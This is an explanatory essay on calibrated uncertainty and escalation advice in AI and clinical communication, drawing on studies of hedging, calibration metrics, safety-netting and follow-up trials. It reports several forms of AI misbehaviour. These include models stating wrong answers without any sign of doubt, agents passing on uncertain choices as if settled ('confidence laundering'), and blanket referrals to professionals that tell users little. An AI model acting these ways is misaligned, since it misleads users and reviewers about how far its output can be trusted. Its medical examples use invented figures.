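A number is more precise, but only calibration makes it trustworthy. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the rate of being right: claims made at 80% should prove true 80% of the time. Suppose a system answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 48 (80%) are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 20 (50%) are right. It is overconfident by ten percentage points in both groups. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

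ECE = (60/100) × |0.90 − 0.80| + (40/100) × |0.60 − 0.50| = 0.10

A perfectly calibrated system can still be little help. If this system said "68%" every time, its ECE would be zero, because 68 of the 100 answers are right, but nobody could tell which 32 to check. Separating right answers from wrong ones is called *discrimination*. Researchers often measure it by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The system that always says "68%" has an AUC of 0.5, no better than a coin toss. The system that uses 90% and 60% has an AUC of about 0.67, despite its worse calibration.

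In *Don't Pick a Winner*, the method's numerical confidence was well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of about 0.01 to 0.05, so a number would probably have been more informative to readers than the word "likely" was. A number that a model simply produces on request may be much less informative. Harsha and colleagues (2023), as cited in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), found that models' stated confidence in their explanations averaged 94%, regardless of the quality of the explanation.

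A frequency, such as "about 8 in 10 answers like this one are correct", expresses the same probability as "80%" but also specifies which answers the figure covers. An unsupported number is harder to write in this form because the writer has to know which answers count as "like this one". Frequencies therefore seem preferable when a developer has measured the system's accuracy on similar cases. Without that measurement, calling an answer "most likely" and naming an alternative is more honest than giving a percentage.

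Even stating uncertainty as a number does not reliably change what people do. Villavicencio and colleagues had 192 people answer eight hard medical questions with help from AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single percentage for the whole answer, a percentage for each step of the reasoning, or shading on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest.

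The single percentage made people less confident in their own answers but hardly changed how often they agreed with the AI (65.7%, against 67.4% with no uncertainty information). Shading the doubtful words raised agreement to 73.0%. Percentages for each step reduced the share of questions on which people searched the web from 34.2% to 24.7%, perhaps because people took the detail as a substitute for checking. No format significantly changed accuracy or reported trust in the AI. The scores came from an older model, GPT-4o mini, and were not selected for quality, so better scores might have helped more.

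### What readers take from AI answers

An AI model may have information about its own reliability that never reaches the reader. In two sets of experiments with 301 people in total, Steyvers and colleagues compared the confidence of three older models, calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to their answers, with the confidence of people who read the models' explanations. The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. The confidence of people reading the models' usual explanations did so less well, with AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60. On the multiple-choice questions, these readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

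Longer explanations increased readers' confidence without improving their ability to spot errors. The AUC for spotting errors was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the answer came with only a phrase such as "I am not sure". A long, fluent argument after an expression of doubt may therefore cancel some of that doubt.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's confidence, to estimate the effect of such matching. With these responses, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They had chosen the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of the same questions. They could recognise a doubtful answer but had no better one to give. Outside an experiment, they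 could have looked it up or asked someone, and a handoff can tell them where.

By default, models usually give no sign that an answer may be wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge (a phrase that expresses doubt). Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but hedging was still a weak predictor of error (AUC 0.56, where 0.5 is chance). When questions left out essential context and the models answered instead of asking for clarification, they stated an assumption or mentioned the gap in only 27 of 471 answers (5.7%). This omission is serious because a reader can correct a stated assumption in seconds.

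Whether a system presents doubt as its own may also matter. Kim and colleagues (2024) compared "I'm not sure, but..." with impersonal wording such as "There is an uncertainty, but...". According to Villavicencio and colleagues, the first-person version reduced reliance on wrong answers and the impersonal one was less effective. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) instead cites the experiment as showing that hedging reduced acceptance without improving accuracy. In both accounts, first-person doubt makes people more cautious, which helps only if they question the answers that are likely to be wrong.

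A longer explanation of why the AI is uncertain may add little. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were slightly less confident in their decisions when the AI reported low certainty, but explaining the AI's uncertainty did not change their confidence or how much they said they relied on the AI.

### The puzzle experiment

Poelitz and colleagues tested whether people would catch an AI system's mistakes if its messages were more informative. They used recordings of a puzzle task in which a person tells an AI partner which piece to place but cannot see the board. If there are two pink spirals, the partner might place the wrong one and report only that it has placed the pink spiral. The researchers asked 210 people to read such exchanges, in which only about 36% of the moves were right, and decide whether to accept each move.

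| What people saw | Accepted wrong moves | Accepted right moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 78.3% | 79.0% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 57.1% | 78.6% |
| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 36.4% | 73.7% |
| The same description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 50.2% | 60.1% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 30.1% | 64.8% |

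People could not tell right moves from wrong ones with the original messages. A precise description helped a great deal because it let them compare the piece the AI had placed with the one they had asked for. The description expressed no doubt, and people thought the AI sounded just as confident as before. When a recipient can check an answer, making it specific may help more than hedging it.

Adding hedges to the wrong moves helped further, though the improvement was statistically borderline (p = 0.049). The researchers placed these hedges using the correct answers, which a working system would not have. When they used the model's own uncertainty instead, hedges were attached to 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. Nearly two-thirds of all the moves were wrong, so hedges placed at random would have done almost as well. People accepted the 13 right moves 49% of the time, compared with 87% when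 they saw only the description. Overall, hedges based on the model's uncertainty were not statistically significantly better or worse than the description alone.

The team also tested what made three models, including GPT-5.5, uncertain. The models' uncertainty rose when the instructions were vague, but it barely rose when the board contained pieces that looked alike, even though the error rate went from 19% to 50%. They tended to settle on one of the similar pieces with almost as much confidence as before.

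Serious illnesses that resemble harmless ones pose the same problem. If a model's uncertainty does not rise when an illness has a close look-alike, that uncertainty is a poor guide to which alternatives the model should mention. This is another reason to base the alternatives on what similar cases have turned out to be.

### Confidence laundering

Uncertainty can also disappear partway through a task. When an AI agent makes a doubtful choice and passes on only the result, such as a search query, number or answer, the next agent treats it as more reliable than it is. Shi and colleagues call this *confidence laundering*.

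In an example from Shi and colleagues, an agent has to choose one of three search queries. It gives them probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2% in one case, and 36%, 34% and 30% in another. Both times it sends the first query, so the next agent sees the same text. Shi and colleagues measure the loss by *entropy*, H = −Σ p log p, which is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when the options are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the entropy is about 0.23 in the confident case and 1.10 in the doubtful one, very close to the maximum for three options. Once the agent commits to a query, the entropy of what it hands over is zero in both cases.

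The next agent can look for signs of trouble in the query, but it cannot tell that the previous agent's choice was nearly a three-way tie. In tests with several models, Shi and colleagues found that passing on an uncertainty signal made the receiving model less overconfident. When they tried to predict a small model's uncertainty from what it handed over, data from its internal states was more informative than a score or a written description. But people cannot read internal states, and the researchers accept that human recipients would need a readable summary.

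The work concerns handoffs between agents, but the same thing can plausibly happen to a person. Suppose an assistant reads a smudged medicine label as 10 mg, although 40 mg is almost as plausible, and writes a dosing schedule. The schedule looks exact, and nothing in it would prompt the person to recheck the label. An unverified claim in an agent's work report can mislead a reviewer in the same way, as can a GP's provisional diagnosis of IBS after the patient has repeated it for a few years.

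An AI system should state an uncertain choice next to the result that depends on it. In a medication schedule, for example, it could write, "I read the strength as 10 mg, but it could be 40 mg. Check the box before you take any." If it only warned at the end that the schedule may contain errors, the person would not know to check the box.

### Whether stated doubt makes people ignore good advice

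Some evidence supports the objection that people who hear about uncertainty will disregard advice they should follow. The parents in the study by Bhise and colleagues were less inclined to follow a doctor who was "not sure". In the puzzle experiment, people accepted only 60% of correct moves when the hedges came from the model's own uncertainty.

Neither result justifies hiding the uncertainty. The parents responded better when the doctor named possible diagnoses, and well-placed hedges in the puzzle experiment only slightly reduced acceptance of right moves. Participants in the study by Cox and colleagues did not lose trust in the more open doctor. The objection is strongest against hedges that are vague or that appear on good and bad answers alike, and many standard AI disclaimers have both faults.

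Much of the remaining danger comes from letting doubt about the explanation weaken the advice on what to do. A doctor may be unsure whether a patient has IBS and still be confident that a colonoscopy would do more harm than good. With new chest pain, the uncertainty is the reason to act, so a system should say, "I can't tell whether this is your heart, so call an ambulance now." A heart attack does not have to be the most likely explanation to justify the call. "You may want to consider calling an ambulance, as I can't be certain" expresses the same doubt but makes the instruction tentative, when only the diagnosis is uncertain.

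### Rewriting an uncertain answer

Suppose the man with the bowel symptoms gives an AI system his age and history. He says that his doctor's tests for coeliac disease, inflammation and hidden blood were all normal, and asks what is wrong with him. A typical cautious answer might read:

> It sounds like you may have irritable bowel syndrome (IBS), which is common and not dangerous. I could be wrong, because many conditions cause similar symptoms. I'm an AI and can't replace medical advice, so it's best to see a healthcare professional if you have any concerns.

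It hedges in every sentence, but he cannot act on any of the hedges. He does not know which other conditions to consider, what would make them more likely, or what should concern him. The one thing he is likely to remember is "not dangerous". A better version might be:

> If you have seen blood in your stool or lost weight without trying, you need an appointment with your doctor, even though your tests were normal. If you haven't, this is most likely irritable bowel syndrome (IBS), which no test can confirm. Your results make inflammatory bowel disease and bowel cancer very unlikely but don't rule them out. A camera examination could tell you more, but for someone with your results the risks usually outweigh the benefits. Any blood you notice later shouldn't be put down to IBS, and your doctor needs to know about it.

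The question comes first because the answer could change what he should do now. The rest gives the most likely explanation, the alternatives, and the test he has not had and why he has not had it. The assistant gives no percentage because it has no measured rate for cases like his. The warning about blood follows the doctor's advice to the chest-pain patient not to blame indigestion. It is there for a time, perhaps a year later, when the man has a new symptom and might put it down to the explanation he already knows.

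## Writing the conditions for escalating

The man with the bowel symptoms now knows not to blame any later bleeding on IBS, and that he needs to tell his doctor about it. This escalation condition gives him a sign to watch for and a person to tell but no deadline, so he could reasonably wait until a routine appointment in four months.

A more detailed condition answers such questions in advance. Cancer Research UK's guidance, reviewed in February 2026, advises clinicians to tell patients when, how and why to seek help, how long symptoms should last, and whom to contact. Friedemann Smith and colleagues add an explicit invitation to return, even with the same complaint.

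### The parts of a condition

Suppose two people consult an AI assistant one afternoon. A 25-year-old man has had a mild ache around his navel since the morning, and his answers to the assistant's questions reveal nothing urgent. A woman has found a damp patch on the ceiling below her bathroom. Both can wait for now. The table shows how to build an escalation condition for each of them, using invented figures that a clinician or a plumber would have to check.

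| Part | Stomach ache | Damp patch |
|---|---|---|
| Observable sign | The pain moves to the lower right, or it hurts to walk or cough | The patch spreads past a pencil line drawn round it |
| Threshold or duration | Either sign lasts an hour | It spreads by more than a finger's width |
| Deadline | 9 tomorrow morning, if he still has the ache | Friday, if the patch is still damp |
| Whom to contact | The emergency department, or his GP if only the deadline has passed | A plumber |
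| How fast | Tonight | The same day, after turning off the water |
| Why it matters | It could be appendicitis | A slow leak can bring down a ceiling |
| Invitation to return | Call even if the ache is no different | Ask again even if the patch looks the same |

Written out, with one faster condition added to each, the advice might read:

> Stay at home for now. If the pain moves to the lower right of your belly, or it starts to hurt when you walk or cough, and either change lasts an hour, go to an emergency department tonight. It could be appendicitis, and an inflamed appendix can burst. If the pain suddenly becomes severe, go at once. If you still have the ache at 9 tomorrow morning, call your GP that day, even if it feels no different.

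> Draw round the patch in pencil now. If it spreads more than a finger's width past the line, turn off the water and call a plumber the same day, because a slow leak can bring down a ceiling. If water reaches a light, don't touch the light or its switch. Turn off the electricity at the main switch and call an electrician straight away. If the patch is still damp on Friday, call a plumber or send me a photo, even if it hasn't spread.

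The recipient has to be able to see or feel the sign. If the condition is "if the leak gets worse", the woman has to compare the patch with her memory of it, but a pencil line lets her see the change. Friedemann Smith and colleagues describe a medical equivalent, the tumbler test for meningococcal disease, in which a parent presses a glass against a rash to see whether it fades. Demonstrating such a test gave people a clearer idea of what to look for than a spoken or written description alone.

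People may think that signs joined by "and" must all be present before they escalate. One doctor in *Role of communicating diagnostic uncertainty in the safety-netting process* advised calling an ambulance for severe chest pain lasting over ten minutes "with sweating and pain going to your arms", and a patient who was not sweating might decide to wait. The stomach-ache advice uses "or" for this reason.

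A threshold applies to a sign that has appeared, while a deadline covers a problem that persists without any new sign. The deadline should be a date or a clock time, because "in a few days" has no clear starting point, especially when someone rereads the chat a week later.

The contact has to be available when the sign appears. If the man's pain moves at ten at night, his GP's number is useless. An assistant may also need to ask where the user lives before it can give the right number.

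Stating the reason for a condition helps people apply it to cases that aren't listed. If the woman understands that the danger is water reaching the wiring, she may also act when water reaches a smoke alarm.

Inviting a person to return is of little use if they bring the same complaint back to an AI system and get the same answer. Cancer Research UK's guidance describes "Jess's rule" in England, under which a GP should reflect and consider reassessing the diagnosis when a patient comes back a third time with the same symptoms or concerns. An assistant could follow a similar rule and refer the person to a professional the third time they ask about the same symptom. If it keeps no record of earlier chats, it can ask the person to keep count: "If you have already asked me about this twice, call your GP instead."

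### What clinicians say

Clinicians often leave several of these parts out. *Safety-netting communication during telephone consultations* (Edwards, Caddick and colleagues, 2026) analysed 96 recorded calls between patients and 20 GPs in south-west England and found 93 instances of safety-netting advice in 58 of the calls. *Safety netting in routine primary care consultations* (Edwards, Ridd and colleagues, 2019) examined 318 recorded consultations, nearly all on video. *Safety-netting advice documentation out-of-hours* (Edwards, Finnikin and colleagues, 2024) looked at what clinicians wrote in 1,886 records from evenings, nights and weekends.

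All three studies counted advice as specific if it named a particular symptom or a time frame. Otherwise it was generic, as in "if it gets worse or doesn't improve, please come back". Naming a place to seek help was not enough to make advice specific.

| | Video, 2014–15 | Telephone, 2023–24 | Out-of-hours records, 2013–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the researchers counted | 390 pieces of advice | 93 pieces of advice | 1,472 consultations with advice |
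| Contained something specific | 47.2% | 64.5% | 47.3% |
| Generic only | 52.8% | 35.5% | 52.7% |
| Gave no time for seeking help | 77.7% | 64.5% | 79.6% |
| Generic when given at the close | 90 of 123 | 13 of 19 | Not applicable |

The telephone figures look better, but the difference may partly come from how the studies categorized advice. The telephone study had a separate category for advice that mixed specific and generic elements, which made up 16.1% of the total, and the video study did not. Advice also needed little detail to count as specific. "If it's not better in 2 weeks, please come back" qualifies because it contains a time, although it names no warning signs.

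GPs gave their most specific advice while discussing the problem. In the telephone study, all 8 pieces of advice given with the diagnosis were at least partly specific, as were 43 of the 62 given while planning treatment. At the end of the consultation, when a GP may be trying to cover several problems at once, most of the advice was generic.

Conditions for escalating often lack a time frame. In the out-of-hours records, clinicians told patients in 622 consultations to seek help if their symptoms persisted, but recorded a time frame in only 124 (19.9%). GPs on the telephone gave one in 17 of 23 consultations, so the written records may leave out some of what clinicians said. Patients also need to know how long an illness should last to tell when it has lasted too long. In the video study, GPs explained the expected course for only 127 of 555 problems.

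Patients do not always accept the advice they hear. In the telephone study, researchers coded resistance or a mismatched reply after 24 of the 93 pieces of advice. When one GP invited a patient to report any problems, the patient answered, "I'll try and just sort it out myself". If the GP had named a specific sign and a time, the patient would at least have known when to stop trying to sort it out alone.

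Parents say they want this detail. *Parental and physician's point-of-view towards antibiotic prescriptions and discharge conversations* (Peeters, van Scheppingen and colleagues, 2022) reports on 70 observed conversations in which doctors at a Dutch emergency department sent children with infections home. The doctors gave safety-netting instructions in 60 of them. About a week later, 44 of the 55 parents who answered questions (80%) said they wanted specific symptoms to watch for and instructions on when and how to return. One mother said that the clearer the alarm symptoms were, "the better we can act on them". This is good evidence of what parents want, but the researchers did not test whether clearer instructions changed what parents did.

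### What AI systems say

AI systems recommend professional help so often that readers learn little from the recommendation. For *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) collected 35,055 answers to mental health questions from 41 models. Another language model coded the answers and found that 85% recommended consulting a professional. The true figure may be lower, because in a sample that people also coded, they found the recommendation in 74% of answers, while the model found it in 85%.

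The researchers wrote each of their 19 cases three ways, as a clinician, a relative or the person concerned might describe it. Models recommended a professional in 95% of answers to relatives and the people concerned, compared with 66% of answers to clinicians. Two cases were controls, one describing normal grief three weeks after a spouse's death and the other everyday stress. The controls accounted for about a tenth of the answers, so even if every answer without a referral came from them, models still recommended a professional in at least about half of the control answers to relatives and the people concerned. A grieving widow advised to see a professional therefore cannot tell whether the model has identified a problem.

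*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with physical complaints. In July 2025, the researchers asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 227 questions from real patients, and 97% of the 908 answers indicated that the person should consult a professional. But the models recommended urgent care more often for more urgent questions.

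Neither study measured how specific the advice was. Reis and colleagues used a five-point scale that places "You should make an appointment" higher than "If your pain persists or gets worse, you should see a doctor". They also scored only the strongest advice in each answer, so an answer with a precise condition and a routine referral counted only as a referral. For someone who can safely stay at home, the condition is more useful than the referral.

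Studies that assess safety-netting directly are more encouraging. Diao, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *A locally deployed large language model for pathology-informed and nurse-reviewed communication support*, gave seven models 54 descriptions of symptoms in people receiving immunotherapy for bladder cancer. Specialist nurses assessed the answers, and doctors checked the riskiest ones.

| Model | Approximate size | Released | Adequate safety-netting |
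|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 7 billion | 2024 | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 2024 | 87.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 2025 | 85.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 670 billion | 2025 | 90.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Undisclosed | 2026 | 96.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Undisclosed | 2026 | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Undisclosed | 2026 | 98.1% |

The hospital's own system was the smallest and weakest, and nearly a third of its answers had inadequate safety-netting. Hospitals still have a reason to choose such models, because they can run them without sending patients' details to another company.

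In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, doctors applied a stricter-sounding test to AI answers from July 2026 about breathing problems. A complete answer had to state which signs should prompt escalation, how urgently to act, and the limits of self-care. On the 100 questions that called for this advice, known as safety-netting, ChatGPT-5.5 met the standard 88% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 79% and Grok 4.1, a 2025 model, 70%.

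The instructions may explain some of the difference between GPT-5.5's two scores. Diao and colleagues told the models to identify warning signs and give safety-netting instructions, while the respiratory study asked only for a clear and concise answer. The cases and the judges also differed. Neither study's standard for an adequate answer explicitly required a reason or an invitation to return with the same complaint, so an answer could pass without these parts of a full condition.

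### Whether specific advice changes behaviour

The evidence for specific advice comes mostly from interviews, surveys and professional opinion. Friedemann Smith and colleagues recommend naming specific situations that should cause concern, but this recommendation has the same basis, because neither of the two randomised trials in their review tested it.

Other papers state the point more firmly than they test it. *How does safety netting for lung cancer symptoms help patients to reconsult* says in its background section, citing earlier work, that safety-netting fails if the advice is not specific enough. *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, a study of answers about diabetic kidney disease, concludes that generic disclaimers alone are unlikely to make up for dangerous omissions. That is sensible, but the researchers assessed text and did not observe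 patients.

The best experimental support comes not from medicine's work on safety-netting but from psychologists' research on *implementation intentions*. These are plans of the form "if situation X arises, I will do Y", rather than bare goals such as "I will exercise more". Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, combined 94 tests and found an average effect of d = 0.65, which means the average person with such a plan did better than about 74% of people without one. Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2024), in *The When and How of Planning*, combined 642 tests and found average effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. Plans worked better when they had an explicit if-then form, when people rehearsed them, and when people were strongly motivated.

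The likely mechanism suits escalation well. Someone who has already linked a situation to an action has less to decide when the situation arises. But an escalation condition differs from the usual plan in ways that could weaken the effect:

- *The goal.* People in these experiments mostly planned for something they wanted to do. Few people want to spend the night in an emergency department, and some will look for reasons to think that the condition has not quite been met.
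- *The cue.* "When I finish breakfast" is unmistakable and happens every day. Pain that may or may not have moved to the right is ambiguous, and may never come.
- *The author.* Participants generally adopted a plan as their own, whereas a patient may only skim an assistant's list.

These studies therefore support using the if-then form more strongly than they support any estimate of how many extra patients would return. They also suggest that, after giving the condition, the assistant could briefly ask the man with the stomach ache how he would get to hospital tonight. Answering would turn the instruction into his own plan and reveal any practical problem, such as having no car, while there is still time to solve it.

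Researchers could easily test whether specific advice works better. They could give everyone the same recommendation and the same signs to watch for, randomly vary whether the advice included a threshold, a deadline and a contact, and record who sought help and whether they needed it. Until someone does this, the strongest argument for specific advice is that people cannot follow instructions they were not given.

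### Dangers missing from the list

Specific advice also carries a risk, because someone given a list of four warning signs may assume a fifth is harmless if it is not on the list. Generic advice such as "come back if you are worried" avoids this risk because it covers anything that worries the person.

Any list of conditions for escalating will have gaps. Sutaria, Devakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the use of red flags by online symptom checkers*, asked four GPs what further symptoms they would ask about in 37 cases. Two experienced colleagues had identified 77 red flags, the symptoms that point to serious illness. The GPs asked about 71.8% of them on average, and the best asked about 77.9%. Four symptom checkers, tested in 2022 and older than today's chatbots, asked about 36.9%. The study measured questions, not warnings, but a doctor who does not think to ask about a symptom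 will probably not think to warn about it either.

The usual remedy for an incomplete list of symptoms is a catch-all clause such as "or if anything else worries you". Clinicians combined specific and general advice in 34.4% of the out-of-hours consultations that included safety-netting. Combining them makes sense, but none of these studies tested whether the clause brings back people whose symptom isn't on the list. The clause also relies on people being worried, which they won't be if they have decided that a new symptom is harmless.

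Three changes would make a catch-all more useful. The first is to say that the list is incomplete and tell the person what to do about other signs: "These are not the only signs that matter. If you notice something new and aren't sure about it, call 111 today." (111 is the NHS advice line in England.) The person then knows what to do when they are unsure as well as when they are worried.

The second is to include a sign that many illnesses share. In the video study, GPs occasionally told patients to return if they could no longer do something, such as walk because of pain. Patients can easily notice that they have lost an ordinary ability, and the cause could be an infection, a blood clot or a torn muscle, so the assistant does not have to guess which. For the damp ceiling, the equivalent might be any sagging, dripping or cracking, whatever the cause.

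The third is the deadline, which may be the best protection. A condition such as "if you still have the ache at 9 tomorrow morning" works even if the assistant never thought of the right disease, as long as the disease does not get better by itself or become dangerous overnight. Adding a deadline takes one sentence, while a list of every possible sign would be too long for most people to use.

### How broad to make the condition

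Broad conditions bring back more people who need help, and more who do not. A simple calculation shows how to balance the two.

Let *p* be the probability that something serious is wrong, given what the recipient has noticed. Let C be the cost of a needless escalation, including the wasted evening, the worry and the clinician's time. Let M be the cost of missing a serious problem, meaning the extra harm compared with catching it promptly. A person who escalates wastes C if nothing is wrong, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)C. A person who waits suffers M if something is wrong, so the expected cost is *p*M. Escalating is better when:

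*p*M > (1 − *p*)C

Rearranged, this gives the threshold:

*p* > C/(C + M)

If missing a serious problem is 99 times as bad as making a needless visit, the person should escalate whenever the probability of serious trouble exceeds 1%. Good advice therefore sends many people to hospital who turn out to be well, and "it's probably nothing" is a poor reason to stay at home.

The same reasoning can help to choose between two wordings. Suppose there are 1,000 handoffs, 20 of which involve an undetected serious problem. A broad condition, such as "come back if the pain gets any worse", brings back 18 of those 20 people, but also 98 of the other 980. A narrow condition, such as "come back if the pain moves to the lower right and hurts when you walk", brings back 12 of the 20 and about 20 of the other 980.

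| | Broad condition | Narrow condition |
|---|---|---|
| Serious problems caught | 18 | 12 |
| Serious problems missed | 2 | 8 |
| Needless returns | 98 | 20 |
| Total cost | 98C + 2M | 20C + 8M |

The broad condition catches 6 more serious problems but causes 78 more needless returns, or 13 for each extra problem caught. It is the better choice if missing a serious problem does more harm than about 13 needless returns.

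This agrees with the threshold formula. The two wordings give different advice to 84 people, of whom 6 have something serious, so *p* for this group is 6/84, or about 7.1%. When M is 13 times C, the threshold C/(C + M) is 1/14, the same value.

Whether to use the broad condition depends on how many of the extra people it brings back have a serious problem, which is 7.1%. The average for everyone who returns under it is 15.5% (18 of 116), which makes the condition look better than it is for those extra people. If a needless visit from a plumber costs £100 and a missed leak costs £800 more than a prompt repair, a visit is worth paying for when the chance of a serious leak is above 100/900, or 11.1%. The average is above that threshold but the extra group is below it, so the narrow condition is cheaper, at £8,400 per 1,000 handoffs compared with £11,400 for the broad one. For possible appendicitis,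 where a miss can mean a burst appendix and a much longer illness, most people would probably choose the broad condition.

The answer also depends on who receives the advice. If only 2 of the 1,000 people had something serious and both conditions were as accurate as before, the broad one would lead to about 133 extra needless returns for each extra problem caught. A single list for every user will therefore be too cautious for some and not cautious enough for others. Diao and colleagues found that models can make some use of individual risk. When they gave Qwen2-7B high-risk features of a patient's cancer, the share of its answers with suitable escalation rose from 55% to 75% across 40 scenarios.

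In practice, nobody knows these numbers precisely, and the harms fall on different people. A missed illness hurts the patient most, while a needless visit also burdens the hospital and everyone else in the waiting room. An AI developer bears neither harm but may be blamed for a death, so it has a reason to recommend a professional in nearly every answer, even if fewer referrals would be better for users.

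### False alarms and later behaviour

The calculation assumes that people act on the condition every time and that one needless visit doesn't affect the next decision, but both assumptions are doubtful.

Friedemann Smith and colleagues cite a systematic review of this problem, *Over-reassurance and undersupport after a 'false alarm'* (Renzi, Whitaker and Wardle, 2015). It covers people who sought help for a possible cancer symptom, got the all-clear, and later developed another symptom. Some of those who delayed seeking help again took the earlier all-clear as a sign that the new symptom was harmless too. Others had felt dismissed the first time and did not want to seem like hypochondriacs. Most of the studies were based on interviews, often with people who did turn out to have cancer, so they are better evidence of how a false alarm can cause delay than of how often it does.

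*Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports that most participants in a laboratory experiment responded to alarms about as often as they expected the alarms to be genuine. If patients treated the broad condition that way, they would act on about 16% of the signs they noticed, and fewer than 3 of the 18 serious problems would be found. Patients with severe pain are unlikely to behave like volunteers at a computer, but even a much smaller drop in response would matter. If everyone followed the narrow condition, the broad one would lose its advantage once people acted on it less than two-thirds of the time.

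Someone who asks a chatbot about every ache may read several warnings a week about when to seek urgent care, while a patient who sees a GP twice a year hears few. Because an emergency almost never follows, the chatbot user has far more opportunity to learn to ignore the warnings. This is a strong argument against attaching them to trivial complaints, even though the system can write them with no effort.

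The response to a needless visit matters as well. Suppose the man with the stomach ache goes to hospital, where the doctors find nothing wrong, and tells the assistant about it the next day. "Good news, it was nothing" could encourage him to dismiss the next pain. A better reply would be:

> You were right to go, because those signs needed checking. Yesterday's result doesn't rule out a problem that develops later. If the pain comes back and moves to the lower right, or it hurts to walk or cough for an hour, go again the same day, even though they found nothing this time.

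## Choosing who checks again, and when

The man with the stomach ache is safe only if he notices that the pain has moved and then does something about it. An AI system can arrange a second look in three ways:

- *Conditional return.* The recipient comes back only if a particular sign appears or the problem persists.
- *Fixed check.* The recipient comes back, or someone inspects the matter, at a set time whether or not anything has changed.
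- *System-initiated contact.* The system gets in touch and asks.

Conditional return takes the least effort, because most people never need to come back. The other two options take effort every time, so they are worth adding only if they catch problems that the recipient would have missed or ignored.

### Two trials in children with fever

Community health workers in many African countries see young children whose fever has no obvious cause. Under World Health Organization guidelines, these workers tell every such family to return on day 3, even if the child has recovered. In Ethiopia, national guidelines have them ask families to return only if the illness persists or gets worse.

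*Universal versus conditional day 3 follow-up for children with non-severe unclassified fever* (Källander, Alfvén and colleagues, 2018) compared the two policies in southern Ethiopia. The researchers randomised 25 health centres, with their 284 health workers, so that all families in one area got the same advice (a *cluster-randomised* design). The 4,595 children were under five and had a fever but no malaria, pneumonia, diarrhoea or danger signs such as convulsions. On day 8 an independent evaluator visited each home and recorded a "treatment failure" if the child still had a fever, had developed one of those illnesses or a danger sign, had been hospitalised or had died. Mullany, van Boetzelaer and colleagues (2018) ran a companion trial, under almost the same title, with 4,434 children in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where malaria is much more common.

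| | Ethiopia, conditional return | Ethiopia, fixed visit | Congo, conditional return | Congo, fixed visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children in the main analysis | 1,993 | 1,953 | 1,931 | 2,210 |
| Went back to the health worker | 7.5% | 94.6% | 9.0% | 78.7% |
| Treatment failure on day 8 | 0.8% | 4.6% | 9.7% | 10.4% |
| Failure, not counting fever alone | 0.35% | 0.15% | 5.6% | 6.7% |
| Deaths | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

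Both were *non-inferiority* trials, which test whether a cheaper option is worse by more than a margin set in advance, here 4 percentage points. Each team subtracted the failure rate with fixed visits from the rate with conditional return, then calculated an upper confidence limit, roughly the worst difference still compatible with the data. In Ethiopia the difference was −3.8 points and the upper limit was 0.65, so conditional return passed easily. In the Congo the difference was −0.7 points but the upper limit was 5.1, so the trial did not show non-inferiority on its main measure. Conditional return did pass there when the researchers counted only fevers they had measured themselves (upper limit 2.5), and also when they excluded fever altogether (2.9).

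A 4-point margin is generous. The Ethiopian team expected about 5% of children to fail with fixed visits and would have accepted 9% with conditional return. The stricter measure is more reassuring because its upper limit in Ethiopia was 0.55 points, or about one extra sick child in 180. With about 2,000 children in each group, both trials were too small to show much about deaths.

The lower failure rate with conditional return in the Ethiopian trial, 0.8% against 4.6% with fixed visits, is almost certainly an accident. One health centre in the fixed-visit group accounted for 78 of the trial's 106 failures. Most were children whose parents reported a continuing fever, and only three had a raised temperature when the evaluator measured it. Without that centre, the failure rate with fixed visits falls to about 0.9%.

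### Why the result may not transfer

Families in Ethiopia knew that an evaluator would visit on day 8. Källander and colleagues think this may have made them follow the advice more carefully than they would in ordinary practice. But it could also have given parents of a mildly ill child a reason to wait. The condition was meant to bring back children who were still ill, yet of the 16 in the conditional group who were still ill on day 8, 15 had not been back to the health worker. All of them recovered within another week.

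The health workers also taught both groups the danger signs, so the trial compared escalation conditions alone with the same conditions plus a fixed visit. It is not evidence for a system that drops the conditions and relies on a date, or for one that says "come back if it continues" without explaining what would be dangerous.

The main analysis is selective too. The abstract describes it as covering families who followed the advice, but the methods section limits it to families who reported *receiving* the right advice and had their day 8 visit on time. An analysis of everyone with a day 8 result gave nearly the same results (0.9% and 4.6%). Neither analysis could include the 416 children whom the evaluators did not reach in time, many of them in villages cut off by the rainy season.

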